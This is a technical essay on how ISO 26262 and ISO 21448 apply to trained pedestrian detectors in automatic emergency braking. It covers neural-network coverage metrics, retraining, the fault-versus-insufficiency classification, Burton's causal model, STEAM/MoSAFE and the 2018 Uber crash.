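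Integration tests carry over best, because the bounding boxes have to reach the braking unit on time and in the right coordinates whatever produced them. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) also recommends comparing the network as trained with the version that runs in the car. Salay and Czarnecki had judged this kind of test, a back-to-back comparison of model and code, inapplicable to machine learning. The disagreement disappears if the trained network counts as the model. The comparison then shows, for example, whether a tool distorted the weights when it rounded them to fit the accelerator, but it cannot expose pedestrians that both versions miss in low sun.

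### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests in which each condition within a decision changes the outcome on its own. According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), ISO 26262 requires statement coverage at ASIL A and MC/DC at ASIL D. If coverage is too low, the team has to add tests or justify the gap.

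A toy detector shows what happens to these measures in a network. Its two inputs range from 0 to 1: *f* is how strongly the image suggests a human figure, and *g* is the strength of the glare. It should request braking whenever *f* exceeds 0.5. It has two neurons. In the definition given in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose training has produced this network:

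- neuron 1 = max(0, *f* − 0.5)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *g* − 0.5)
- score = neuron 1 − neuron 2

The car brakes if the score is positive. One weight is wrong, because glare should not count against a pedestrian. The weight of neuron 2 in the score should be 0, and it is −1. Written as loops, the program is:

```
for each neuron j:
    s = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        s = s + weight[j][i] * input[i]
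    if s > 0:  value[j] = s
    else:      value[j] = 0
score = 0
for each neuron j:
    score = score + output_weight[j] * value[j]
if score > 0:  request braking
```

| Situation | *f* | *g* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, little glare | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Brakes, correctly |
| Empty road, strong glare | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Does not brake, correctly |
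| Pedestrian, strong glare | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Does not brake, wrongly |
| Pedestrian, moderate glare | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Brakes, correctly |

The test with a pedestrian in little glare executes every statement. Both neurons use the same code, and because one sum is positive and the other negative, the test covers both sides of the ReLU decision. The test with an empty road in strong glare takes the only remaining branch, for a score that is not positive. MC/DC requires no further tests because every decision in the program has just one condition. The two tests therefore achieve 100% statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, and the detector passes both despite the wrong weight. With the correct weight, the same tests would produce the same coverage.

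A programmer could have written a rule with the same fault, giving the same result as the network for every pair of inputs: brake if *f* > 0.5 and *g* < *f*. For this code, MC/DC requires a test in which the figure is strong enough and the glare alone prevents braking. That test is the pedestrian in strong glare, and comparing its result with the requirement reveals the fault. Coverage is informative for code because programmers write each distinction in the behaviour as a condition. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) makes this point about MC/DC and adds that nobody can enforce the meaning of an individual neuron.

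In a 2017 paper, Cheng and colleagues noted that one test satisfies MC/DC when the activation function is a smooth curve, because the neurons then contain no branch. For ReLU they called MC/DC intractable, because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, reaching 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a hundred neurons. But MC/DC does not require every combination, and for a program written as loops it requires very little. The measures in Part 6 fail because they are too easy to satisfy. Measurements on real networks agree with the toy example. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% code coverage on every network tested.

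*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34%, so neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage, but it is still too easy. The two tests of the toy detector activate both its neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs achieved full neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small network for handwritten digits, while many problematic inputs remained undiscovered. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed four stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment with an MC/DC-inspired criterion on one image classifier. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images, sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial inputs, which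 are images altered to deceive the network (correlation −0.54). The correlation should have been positive if the criterion favoured test sets that expose more errors.

Testers who rely on coverage assume that inputs which exercise the same code either all fail or all pass. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) explains that this assumption does not hold for networks. In the toy detector, moderate and strong glare activate the same two neurons, yet the car brakes for one pedestrian and not the other. A tester who tried every combination of active and inactive neurons could still miss the fault.

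Engineers can measure how well the test images cover road conditions instead of how well they cover the network. In the method of Cheng and colleagues from 2018, experts list conditions such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians, and divide each into classes. Twenty conditions with three classes each have 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, so the method requires only that the images include every combination of classes for each pair of conditions. There are 190 pairs with nine combinations each, or 1,710 in all, but each image supplies one combination for every pair, so a few dozen well-chosen images could be enough. Experts can also require more images for important classes. In the toy example, testing every combination of figure and glare would have exposed the wrong weight. The method fits Part 6, which recommends equivalence classes for deriving test cases, but it finds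 only problems that involve conditions the experts have listed.

### How much of Part 6 still applies

The two assessments by Salay and his colleagues refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 because they predate both the 2018 edition and the first SOTIF specification. They remain useful because they go through the software requirements in detail. ISO later published its own gap analysis in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800.

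In 2017, Salay and colleagues identified five areas of ISO 26262 that machine learning affects: new hazards, such as drivers who trust the automation too much; new kinds of fault, such as a flawed training set; the use of training sets in place of specifications; the use of machine learning for whole systems; and the required software techniques. They counted 75 techniques in Part 6 and sorted the 34 that apply to units by whether they suit a trained model. Boundary-value tests work unchanged, as does fault injection, in which an engineer can break links or alter weights at random. Walk-throughs need adaptation because people cannot read the weights. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply at all. Many others did, but most of the highly recommended ones among them belonged to the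 lower ASILs. They proposed that ISO state the intent of each technique, such as clarity, and let engineers choose a suitable way to achieve it.

In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki restate the affected requirements of Part 6 one by one for machine learning and amend them where they can. Of the 14 existing requirements they discuss, four do not apply directly: two on programming languages and coding guidelines, one on design principles and one on structural coverage. The others apply at least in part, several with changes. The report also adds 12 requirements, including some on data collection, choice of model and training.

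One of the 12 applies at the start of development. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they have to program the component that meets it rather than train one. Salay and Czarnecki would use a trained component to detect pedestrians but a programmed one to detect obstacles, which they consider precisely specifiable. ISO's radar example suggests that obstacles are harder to specify than they assume. A drinks can on the road is an object, but the car should not make an emergency stop for it, so somebody has to define which objects count as obstacles.

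They also scored the standard's verification and testing methods, which are among the 83 methods they count in Part 6. A highly recommended method has a weight of 2, a recommended one a weight of 1. The score for an ASIL is the total weight of the methods that remain usable, divided by the total weight of all methods of that type. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores are:

| Obstacle | Verification methods | Testing methods |
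|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, a case the table does not include. A method that fails under one obstacle does not become usable when a second is added, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, remain usable. Radlak and colleagues object that Salay and his co-authors did not assess how effective the remaining methods are against the new kinds of failure. For instance, a requirements-based test still counts as usable even if the only requirements left concern the format of the bounding boxes.

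ISO 21448 did not fill this gap at the time. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the draft SOTIF specification covered performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but had no process requirements for software development comparable to Part 6 of ISO 26262.

### The code and tools around the weights

More recent work divides the detector more finely. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standards to software that estimates a battery's state of charge with a trained model. The system as a whole, its conventional elements and even the parts of the AI system that are not models, such as pre-processing, stay under ISO 26262. Only the model comes under ISO/PAS 8800. The case is simpler than pedestrian detection, because state of charge is a quantity that engineers can measure, and the study leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no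 complex sensors. But the dividing line also suits a camera-based AEB:

| Part of the system | What ISO 26262 evidence can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code and drivers | They process each frame as designed | Whether the weights give the right boxes |
| Compilers and conversion tools | The program in the car matches its source and the trained network | Whether the trained network is right |
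| Data-pipeline software | Images and labels reach training uncorrupted | Whether the labels are correct and the images representative |
| Training software | It performs the specified optimisation | Whether the optimisation leads to safe behaviour |
| Change control | Which data, code and settings produced a release | What else a change to the data has altered |

ISO 26262 also requires confidence in software tools, under Part 8, because a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. Salay and Czarnecki require engineers to verify their machine learning tools against documented requirements and, ideally, to qualify them. Radlak and colleagues include tool qualification among the affected processes. Checking these tools is worthwhile because a bug in a labelling program could shift every box by ten pixels and spoil the training set.

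But qualification achieves less for training software than for a compiler. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of a program, so if engineers have shown that the braking unit's source code is right, the machine code is right as well. Training software starts instead from labelled images, which specify the desired output only for those images, and many different sets of weights fit them about equally well. Even with correct labels, training software that works correctly can therefore produce a detector that misses pedestrians in fog.

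### Retraining

When programmers change the braking unit, an impact analysis based on traceability limits what they have to retest. Suppose the detector team adds 5,000 images taken in low sun and retrains the network. Retraining adjusts weights that the detector also uses to find children in the rain. Detection of these children may improve or get worse, even though nobody has changed the rain images. An impact analysis would identify the detector as the one affected unit and could not narrow the effect further.

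Training on the same images again can also produce a different network. Salay and colleagues explain that training programs for powerful models usually search for a local optimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment improves, and there can be many of these. Two networks trained on the same images may therefore have very different weights even if they behave similarly. They conclude that this makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

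A better average can also hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed 1,000 of 100,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 900. The new detector may have missed 700 of the same people as before, plus 200 whom the old one had found. If most of those 200 are children, the update has made the car more dangerous for children, but a team that compares only the two miss rates will see just an improvement from 1% to 0.9%.

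The team can run the complete test set through the new detector, which takes computing time but no new driving. For known cases, this full retest can replace the impact analysis. For unknown cases, the team can replay recordings from the endurance run. Replay reveals a new miss only if someone knows where the pedestrians in the recording were, and it cannot show how traffic would have reacted if the car had braked at different moments.

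According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), ISO 26262 was designed for cars whose functions are fixed at production, and it has no normative process for recertifying safety claims when an update changes a car after sale. UN Regulation No. 156, on software update management, meets part of this need. For conventional software, a careful manufacturer can meet much of the rest through change management under Part 8, but that process lacks a usable impact analysis for a retrained detector.

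### Rigour over data and training

Radlak and colleagues, who work at the functional safety company exida, argue that engineers can apply ISO 26262 to machine learning without a separate standard. ISO 26262 often names a method, such as fault injection, without defining it in detail, so a team can choose an equivalent for networks. The paper assigns the work on data and training to existing ISO 26262 documents, starting in the concept phase. In its example of a lane detector, the software safety requirements specify the images, the labelling policy and the performance measures. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10%. Unit design produces a network with frozen weights. The team tests ten independently trained networks to check that training gives reproducible results.

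Work of this kind can catch faults that code inspection would miss. In the same example, an analysis shows that the second set of labels is the first set shifted by a constant distance, so the two sets were not independent. Code-level evidence is indirect too, since a program can pass inspection and reach full MC/DC and still contain bugs. Anyone who accepts rigour in place of proof that code is correct has some reason to accept it for data and training.

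The analogy fails because a detector would still make errors after perfect data work, whereas a braking unit programmed without mistakes would meet its specification. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of these errors. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the desired function exactly, the training images are only a sample of all possible images, and the training program may stop before it finds the best weights. Ordinary errors, such as rounding, add to these. Rigorous work, such as collecting more images, can reduce the errors from the three sources, but no review can show that they are gone.

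A 2017 experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows that records of the training data may reveal little about whether the trained network is safe. The network suggests motorway manoeuvres from 84 inputs, including the positions of nearby vehicles, and must never suggest a fast move to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. The team validated that the training data contained no such manoeuvre, then trained several networks on the same data. They calculated the worst case for each using formal verification, a mathematical analysis that covers all permitted inputs. The highest sideways speed that a network could suggest towards an occupied lane ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and for some networks the safety property could not be guaranteed. The networks differed in size, so the spread may not be due only to chance in training. But the data records were equally good for all of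 them, and only an analysis of the finished networks identified which were safe.

That analysis is hard to repeat for a pedestrian detector. Cheng's network took "a vehicle on the left" as an input, so the team could write the safety property as a formula. A camera-based detector takes pixels as input, and a formula would need a definition of a pedestrian, which is missing. Network size is another obstacle. The search for the worst case ran out of time on the largest network, labelled 4×60, although the team proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Nine years later, *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* still describes deep-learning perception models as beyond conventional methods of formal verification.

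Radlak and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and have not validated it. They expect that existing manufacturers could not cover every aspect of it without cooperation between industry and academia. They object that Salay's work did not measure effectiveness, but the same objection applies to their own proposal. Nobody has yet shown how much a third labeller or a reproducibility test lowers the risk from the finished detector.

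Measured performance is the main evidence left. Salay and Czarnecki would derive a maximum error rate from the safety requirements and their ASIL, and use architectural measures where training cannot achieve that rate. Measured performance can be strong evidence about a detector, and stronger than coverage. But SOTIF engineers also test the detector on representative images. If the functional safety engineers use the same images to show that the weights contain no systematic fault, ISO 26262 no longer gives ISO 21448 independent support on this point. If those images include none with low sun, for example, neither team's tests will show how the detector performs in that condition.

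## Whether an error of a trained network is a fault or an insufficiency

When a trained detector misses a pedestrian, somebody has to decide whether the cause was a fault, which belongs to the functional safety team, or a functional insufficiency, which belongs to the SOTIF team. ISO 21448 can exclude faults only if engineers can make this decision. They can make it when a chip locks up, but when the cause lies in a network's weights, the definitions often support either answer.

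### The definitions side by side

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail. A fault may produce an error, which the same standard defines as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value" (quoted in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023). A missing bounding box around a real pedestrian is therefore an error whatever caused it, and only the cause can determine which standard applies.

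| | Systematic fault (ISO 26262) | Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | An abnormal condition with a definite cause in specification, design or production | A gap in a specification, or a limit of technical capability |
| When it has an effect | Whenever the right conditions recur | When a triggering condition activates it |
| Remedy | A change to the design or the process | A better design, or a restriction on use |
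| Why it counts | The element can fail to do what its designers intended | It contributes to hazardous behaviour |

A detector that misses pedestrians in low sun can be classed as having either a systematic fault or a functional insufficiency. Like a systematic fault, the miss may have a definite cause (too few training images with low sun), recurs every time the detector is given the same image, and can only be removed by changing the design. ISO (2022) acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard because they need different measures.

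The last row of the table separates the two terms but doesn't make them exclusive. ISO calls a limit a functional insufficiency only once engineers have established that it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until then, it is a "potential" functional insufficiency. Whether something is a fault depends on whether it departs from what the designers intended, and engineers don't have to show that it contributes to harm. A badly trained detector can meet the conditions for both terms.

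Whether an error is a fault depends largely on what counts as abnormal, since intended behaviour includes the inherent limits of the technology. A radar's data sheet may state these limits, but for a trained detector the team has to choose a figure, such as finding 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres. That requirement allows one miss in a hundred, so no single miss is abnormal, and only the miss rate over many pedestrians can violate the requirement.

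A stricter requirement makes more errors count as departures from it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests limiting the number of successive errors, or requiring errors to be spread equally across classes of input. A detector that finds 99% of all pedestrians but only half of those in wheelchairs would meet a requirement to find 99% of pedestrians but violate a requirement to spread errors equally. Whether the same network's errors count as abnormal therefore depends partly on how the team words its requirements.

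### Five causes of the same missed pedestrian

**A quantisation bug** is the easiest case to classify. Quantisation replaces trained weights with coarser numbers that suit the accelerator. If the conversion tool works in steps of 0.01, it stores a weight of 0.126 as 13 steps, or 0.13. If a bug then makes the inference code read each step as 0.02, the weight becomes 0.26 and the network may miss a pedestrian. This is a systematic fault, and engineers can prove it by comparing the network in the car with the network as trained. Correct rounding can also cause a miss if the change from 0.126 to 0.13 pushes a score just below the detection threshold. That miss is a performance insufficiency, because the tool worked as specified.

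**A corrupted weight in memory** is a random hardware fault. Here too engineers have a reference, the original file of weights.

**A scene unlike the training data**, such as a person on stilts in a carnival costume, can cause an error. Mohseni and colleagues class inputs from outside the training distribution as unknown and unsafe situations, which SOTIF work has to reduce, and inputs from outside the operational design domain as known and unsafe ones. No step in producing the network went wrong, so the error is an insufficiency. This is less clear if the city holds a carnival every year, because a reviewer could argue that the team should have planned for it.

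Suppose a network misses a wheelchair user because its training images contained none. If the data plan called for 2,000 images of wheelchair users and the collection team forgot them, the product departs from a written requirement, and there is a good case for calling the error a systematic fault. If the plan did not mention wheelchair users, the error resembles ISO's example of an uncommon road sign that nobody put in the specification, which ISO calls an insufficiency of specification. The images, the weights and the missed person are the same in both cases, and only the plan differs.

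Even the second version does not clearly fall under ISO 21448. A systematic fault can originate in a specification, so a functional safety engineer could also treat the forgotten line as a fault under ISO 26262. ISO 21448:2022 covers specification gaps in single elements as well as in the vehicle-level function. It also counts derived requirements as part of the specification, even if the company does not call them that, so a data plan could qualify. Koopman and Widen put incomplete requirements generally outside the scope of ISO 26262, which would place the forgotten line under ISO 21448, though "generally" allows exceptions.

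Classifying a conventional bug also depends on documents, but a requirement for the braking unit describes how the unit should behave, while the data plan describes the images to collect. A team could collect all 2,000 images of wheelchair users that the plan calls for and still train a detector that misses wheelchair users.

Wrong labels best fit both classes, fault and insufficiency. Suppose the labelling policy requires a box around every visible person, but the labellers skipped people half hidden behind parked cars. They made a mistake in production and broke a written rule, as with a systematic fault. Salay and Czarnecki write that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. The detector would therefore score better on a test against the same labels if it ignored these people. Under ISO 21448,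 its poor performance on half-hidden pedestrians is a performance insufficiency, and a parked car is part of the triggering condition.

| Cause | Reference for comparison | Fault? | Insufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation bug | The network as trained | Yes | No |
| Corrupted weight | The original file of weights | Yes | No |
| Scene unlike the training data | Usually none | No, unless the plan called for such scenes | Yes |
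| Group absent from the data | The data plan, if it mentions the group | Arguable | Yes |
| Wrong labels | The labelling policy | Yes | Yes |

An engineer who has a recording of the missed pedestrian can start to narrow down the cause by running the recorded frame through the archived original network. If the original finds the pedestrian, something went wrong in the copy or in running it. If the original also misses the pedestrian, the cause lies in the data, the training or the choice of network, and is much harder to narrow down further. If the team corrected the labels and retrained, a successful detection would suggest that the labels were to blame, but a second training run on the old labels might also have found the pedestrian. Causes can also combine, as when half-hidden people are both rare in the images and badly labelled.

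The line that engineers can test is therefore the one between the trained network and its execution. BSI, the British standards body, uses this line in a worked example about a traffic-sign detector. The example covers errors from insufficiencies of the machine learning component, on the assumption that someone else handles random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform. This convention gives every team a clear task, but it also classes wrong labels as insufficiencies, even though they come from a mistake.

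### How ISO classifies training errors

ISO has used the vocabulary of both faults and insufficiencies. In Annex G of the 2019 specification, on off-line training, it writes that training "has the potential to introduce systematic faults". It adds that, because the process can be critical to safety, the data collection and learning system may need to be developed according to safety standards, with attention to unintended bias or distortion in the data. ISO calls the software tool qualification in Part 8 of ISO 26262 a good basis for an argument about the tools, but warns that training can need additional attention.

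The annex also recommends a process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA), a technique from manufacturing in which a team asks how each step of a process could go wrong, what the effect would be, and whether anyone would notice. ISO suggests examining the coverage and diversity of vehicles, drivers, routes, driving conditions and structured tests, then the annotation and how it is checked.

Annex G gives this advice in a document whose Scope excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. If training errors are systematic faults and ISO 26262 covers them, the advice is outside that Scope. If ISO 26262 does not cover them, the advice is within the Scope, but the assumption that ISO 26262 deals with systematic faults is too broad. Annex G is informative, meaning it contains guidance and no requirements, so ISO did not have to resolve this question.

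In the 2022 standard, the guidance on machine learning moved to Annex D, which is also informative. Section D.2 is titled "Implications for Machine Learning", according to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023). *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) reports that, under the standard, engineers should identify potential functional insufficiencies associated with the specification of machine learning and with its measurement data, and that section D.2.5 describes an analysis of the off-line training process. On this account, ISO now treats weaknesses in specification and data as sources of insufficiencies, while the analysis of training continues a theme of Annex G.

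The Introduction to the 2022 text also suggests this. It lists ways a system can be hazardous even when free from the faults addressed in ISO 26262, including a failure to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. It adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. The row for AI-based algorithms in ISO's list of causes suggests the same, but it leaves open which training errors count as insufficiencies.

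Schmitt and colleagues, from the automated-truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, complain that the standards mention the need to make machine learning safe but prescribe no specific techniques for the whole process. Their method carries out the PFMEA that ISO recommended in 2019. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and list possible failures and remedies for each. Teams rate every failure for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. In an invented example, wrong labels rated 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection would score 252. The 7 means that existing checks would probably miss the wrong labels.

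The list mixes faults and insufficiencies. Sensor messages lost in transmission look like a fault, and an incomplete data request looks like an insufficiency of specification. Data that arrive so late that the season has changed could be either. The label hardly matters for preventing errors, because the team has to examine every step anyway, but it matters more when two teams divide the work.

### A defect between two assumptions

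ISO 26262 takes the specified function as its reference, and ISO 21448 assumes an implementation free of ISO 26262 faults. As a result, a training defect can be left unaddressed under both standards. In the example of half-hidden pedestrians, the functional safety team finds that the inference code is correct, the tools are qualified and the car runs the network exactly as trained. It concludes that the detector has reached a limit of its performance, which is SOTIF work. The SOTIF team traces the missed detections to the labellers' mistake and concludes that this is a systematic fault, which it may leave to ISO 26262. Each team can cite a text to support its conclusion, and neither would find a detailed method for auditing labels in the body of its own standard if it accepted the task.

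In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study on machine learning in safety-critical systems, practitioners said that ISO 26262 gives guidance on how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable but none on software that fails probabilistically. One said of the need for representative data that "ISO 26262 is not covering that right now". Salay and colleagues had already recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 require fault detection techniques designed for the stages of machine learning development.

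*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds no measure in ISO 26262 for validating the functional and technical safety concepts when sensors are noisy. For automation level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a numerical limit on vehicle risk down into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but the paper finds its guidance on how to do this vague. The paper also notes that companies have to coordinate the activities and documents of two frameworks because ISO does not equate insufficiencies with faults.

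The ambiguity can also distort test results. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 10,000 pedestrians in validation, a rate of 0.4%, and engineers trace 25 of the misses to wrong labels. They correct the labels, retrain the network and close the 25 cases as repaired bugs. If they report the remaining 15 as the SOTIF result, the reported rate falls to 0.15%. Because retraining may have added new misses, they have to measure the rate again, preferably on pedestrians they did not use for the correction.

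Defenders of the standards can reply that ISO has already assigned insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, whatever else they might be called. The wording of ISO 21448 supports them, because it excludes only "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series". If ISO 26262 has no suitable methods for bad labels, one can argue that it does not cover them and that the SOTIF team remains responsible for them. The defect they cause is also present in every test car, so SOTIF tests can expose its effects even if nobody knows the cause.

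This reply is convincing about responsibility but weaker on method. Salay and Czarnecki objected that the draft SOTIF specification had no software-level counterpart to Part 6. That objection is still reasonable for the 2022 standard, which has no clause devoted to developing software or training a network and puts its guidance on machine learning in an informative annex. A SOTIF team therefore has to find its own methods for checking data and labels, or wait for tests to expose the effects of errors in them, which works badly for rare groups of people.

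Czarnecki and Kuwajima take an intermediate position. They regard component insufficiencies as a subject of both standards, but judge that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover those of AI components. Their abstract refers to "safety faults" that stem from specification insufficiencies and performance limitations. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so it does not require a choice between fault and insufficiency at the outset.

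### Burton's causal model

If the same defect can be both a fault and an insufficiency, it may help to separate its origin from its effect. Burton does this by adapting a classic model of dependability, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state and the erroneous state to a failure. In the version for machine learning, the chain has these links:

1. A limitation in the training data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency in the trained model.
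2. A triggering condition in the input uncovers the insufficiency, and the model produces an erroneous output.
3. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, fails to compensate for the error.
4. The system takes an unsafe action.

Software and hardware faults in the execution platform have a similar chain, which Burton leaves to ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

In this model, the labellers' mistake is a cause and the poor detection of half-hidden people is the resulting insufficiency. The mistake can be called a process fault and the weakness an insufficiency without contradiction, because the two terms refer to different links in the causal chain. Label audits address the cause, while plausibility checks are meant to stop the error from becoming a failure.

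The safety requirement takes the form of a contract. Let A be the assumptions about the operating environment and G the guarantees that the output must meet. Ideally, every input that satisfies A would give an output that satisfies G. Since nobody can prove this for all images, Burton uses a probabilistic condition:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, and the probability weights each input by how likely it is to occur in operation. In practice, the team measures a failure rate λ on a sample and checks that 1 − λ exceeds AC. Burton warns that this check treats all sampled inputs as equally probable, while the true distribution is never fully known.

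Suppose, as an invented example, that a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are half hidden. The detector misses 50 of the half-hidden pedestrians and 50 of the other 9,900. The measured failure rate is 1%, so the detector meets the required detection rate of 98%. If one pedestrian in ten is half hidden on the road, the actual failure rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 5.5%, and the detector falls well short of the requirement. A gap in the data can thus both weaken the detector and hide the weakness. If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, the result does not include the 50 misses of half-hidden pedestrians.

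Burton therefore treats direct measurement as only one category of evidence. The argument also needs targeted tests for insufficiencies and evidence of how well the post-processing stops errors. The paper offers a framework for arguments and reports no experiment, so it does not show how much any of these measures reduces risk. Burton expects that for many applications, no convincing argument will be possible without further restrictions on where the system operates or what people expect of it.

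### STEAM and MoSAFE

Burton's chain explains where an error comes from. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, of the University of Waterloo and the supplier DENSO, examine which errors are dangerous. A car can usually make up for one missed frame by braking a little harder afterwards, but a series of missed frames may cause a crash. Their model, STEAM, therefore adds time to ISO's chain of cause and effect. It describes a hazardous error pattern for each element, such as how long in total a detector fails to report an obstacle, and a hazardous behaviour pattern for the vehicle, such as the total time without braking.

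STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input, the resulting harm, or both. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Its colour affects only the input, which is the camera image, and road friction affects only the harm. Only conditions that affect the input can be triggering conditions.

The accompanying method, MoSAFE, works backwards from the vehicle to the detector. Engineers model the car's driving policy, inject deviations and find those that lead to a crash. They then derive the error patterns in each module that could produce those deviations, using conservative approximations where an exact answer would be too complex. This gives an upper limit on how often each pattern may occur, which can serve as a requirement for an AI component. The method is one way to do the breakdown from vehicle to component that ISO left vague.

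In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently at 1 m/s² and stop five metres short. If braking stops for a while, the car has to brake harder afterwards, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². The required deceleration at speed v and distance d is v² / (2(d − 5)). Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how long braking can be absent in total before a crash becomes possible, and how severe the crash could be for belted occupants in the front seats:

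| Total time without braking | Worst possible result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No crash |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | S3 |

How long a gap must last to cause a crash depends on when it begins. With the same figures, a single gap at the start would have to last about 6.9 seconds. The limit of 1.97 seconds applies to a gap that begins when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres from the obstacle, because in the model the car then accelerates again. The table gives the worst case over all timings.

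The longest approach has 150 steps of a tenth of a second each, and at least 19 steps without braking are needed to cause a crash. This calculation does not depend on why braking stopped, so 19 missed detections are equally dangerous whether they come from wrong labels, an unusual scene or a corrupted weight.

The cause of the misses affects how probable the hazardous pattern is. Two detectors may both miss the obstacle in 5% of frames, with each miss interrupting the braking for one step. The first detector's misses are independent, so the probability of 19 or more in the 150 steps of an approach is about 2 in 10,000. The second detector misses one type of obstacle in every frame and finds all other types in every frame. That type appears in 5% of approaches, so the hazardous pattern occurs in 5% of approaches, about 250 times as often as with the first detector. Wrong labels or a group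 missing from the training data can cause such persistent misses, and the average miss rate per frame does not distinguish the two detectors.

STEAM and MoSAFE therefore give both safety teams a common measure of danger. They do not include a method for auditing a data set, and the figures above are for one braking policy and one stationary obstacle.

### Two events on public roads

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other object. With each change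 the system discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was crossing. Once it recognised the danger, a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent needless braking, postponed its response.

The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 noted no faults or diagnostic messages in the self-driving system. Most of what the investigators described fits ISO 21448, although its first version did not appear until 2019. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification. The loss of the earlier positions and the one-second delay were also part of the design. The changing classifications look like a performance insufficiency, and they illustrate STEAM's argument about time, because the sequence of labels spoiled the prediction.

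The cause of the classifier's instability is less clear, because the NTSB's findings do not establish whether a trained network produced the changing labels or whether its training data included people pushing bicycles. If the data plan had required examples of such people and the team had omitted them, the same sequence of labels could count as the result of a systematic fault. The investigators identified the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Calling the classifier's error a fault or an insufficiency would not change those findings.

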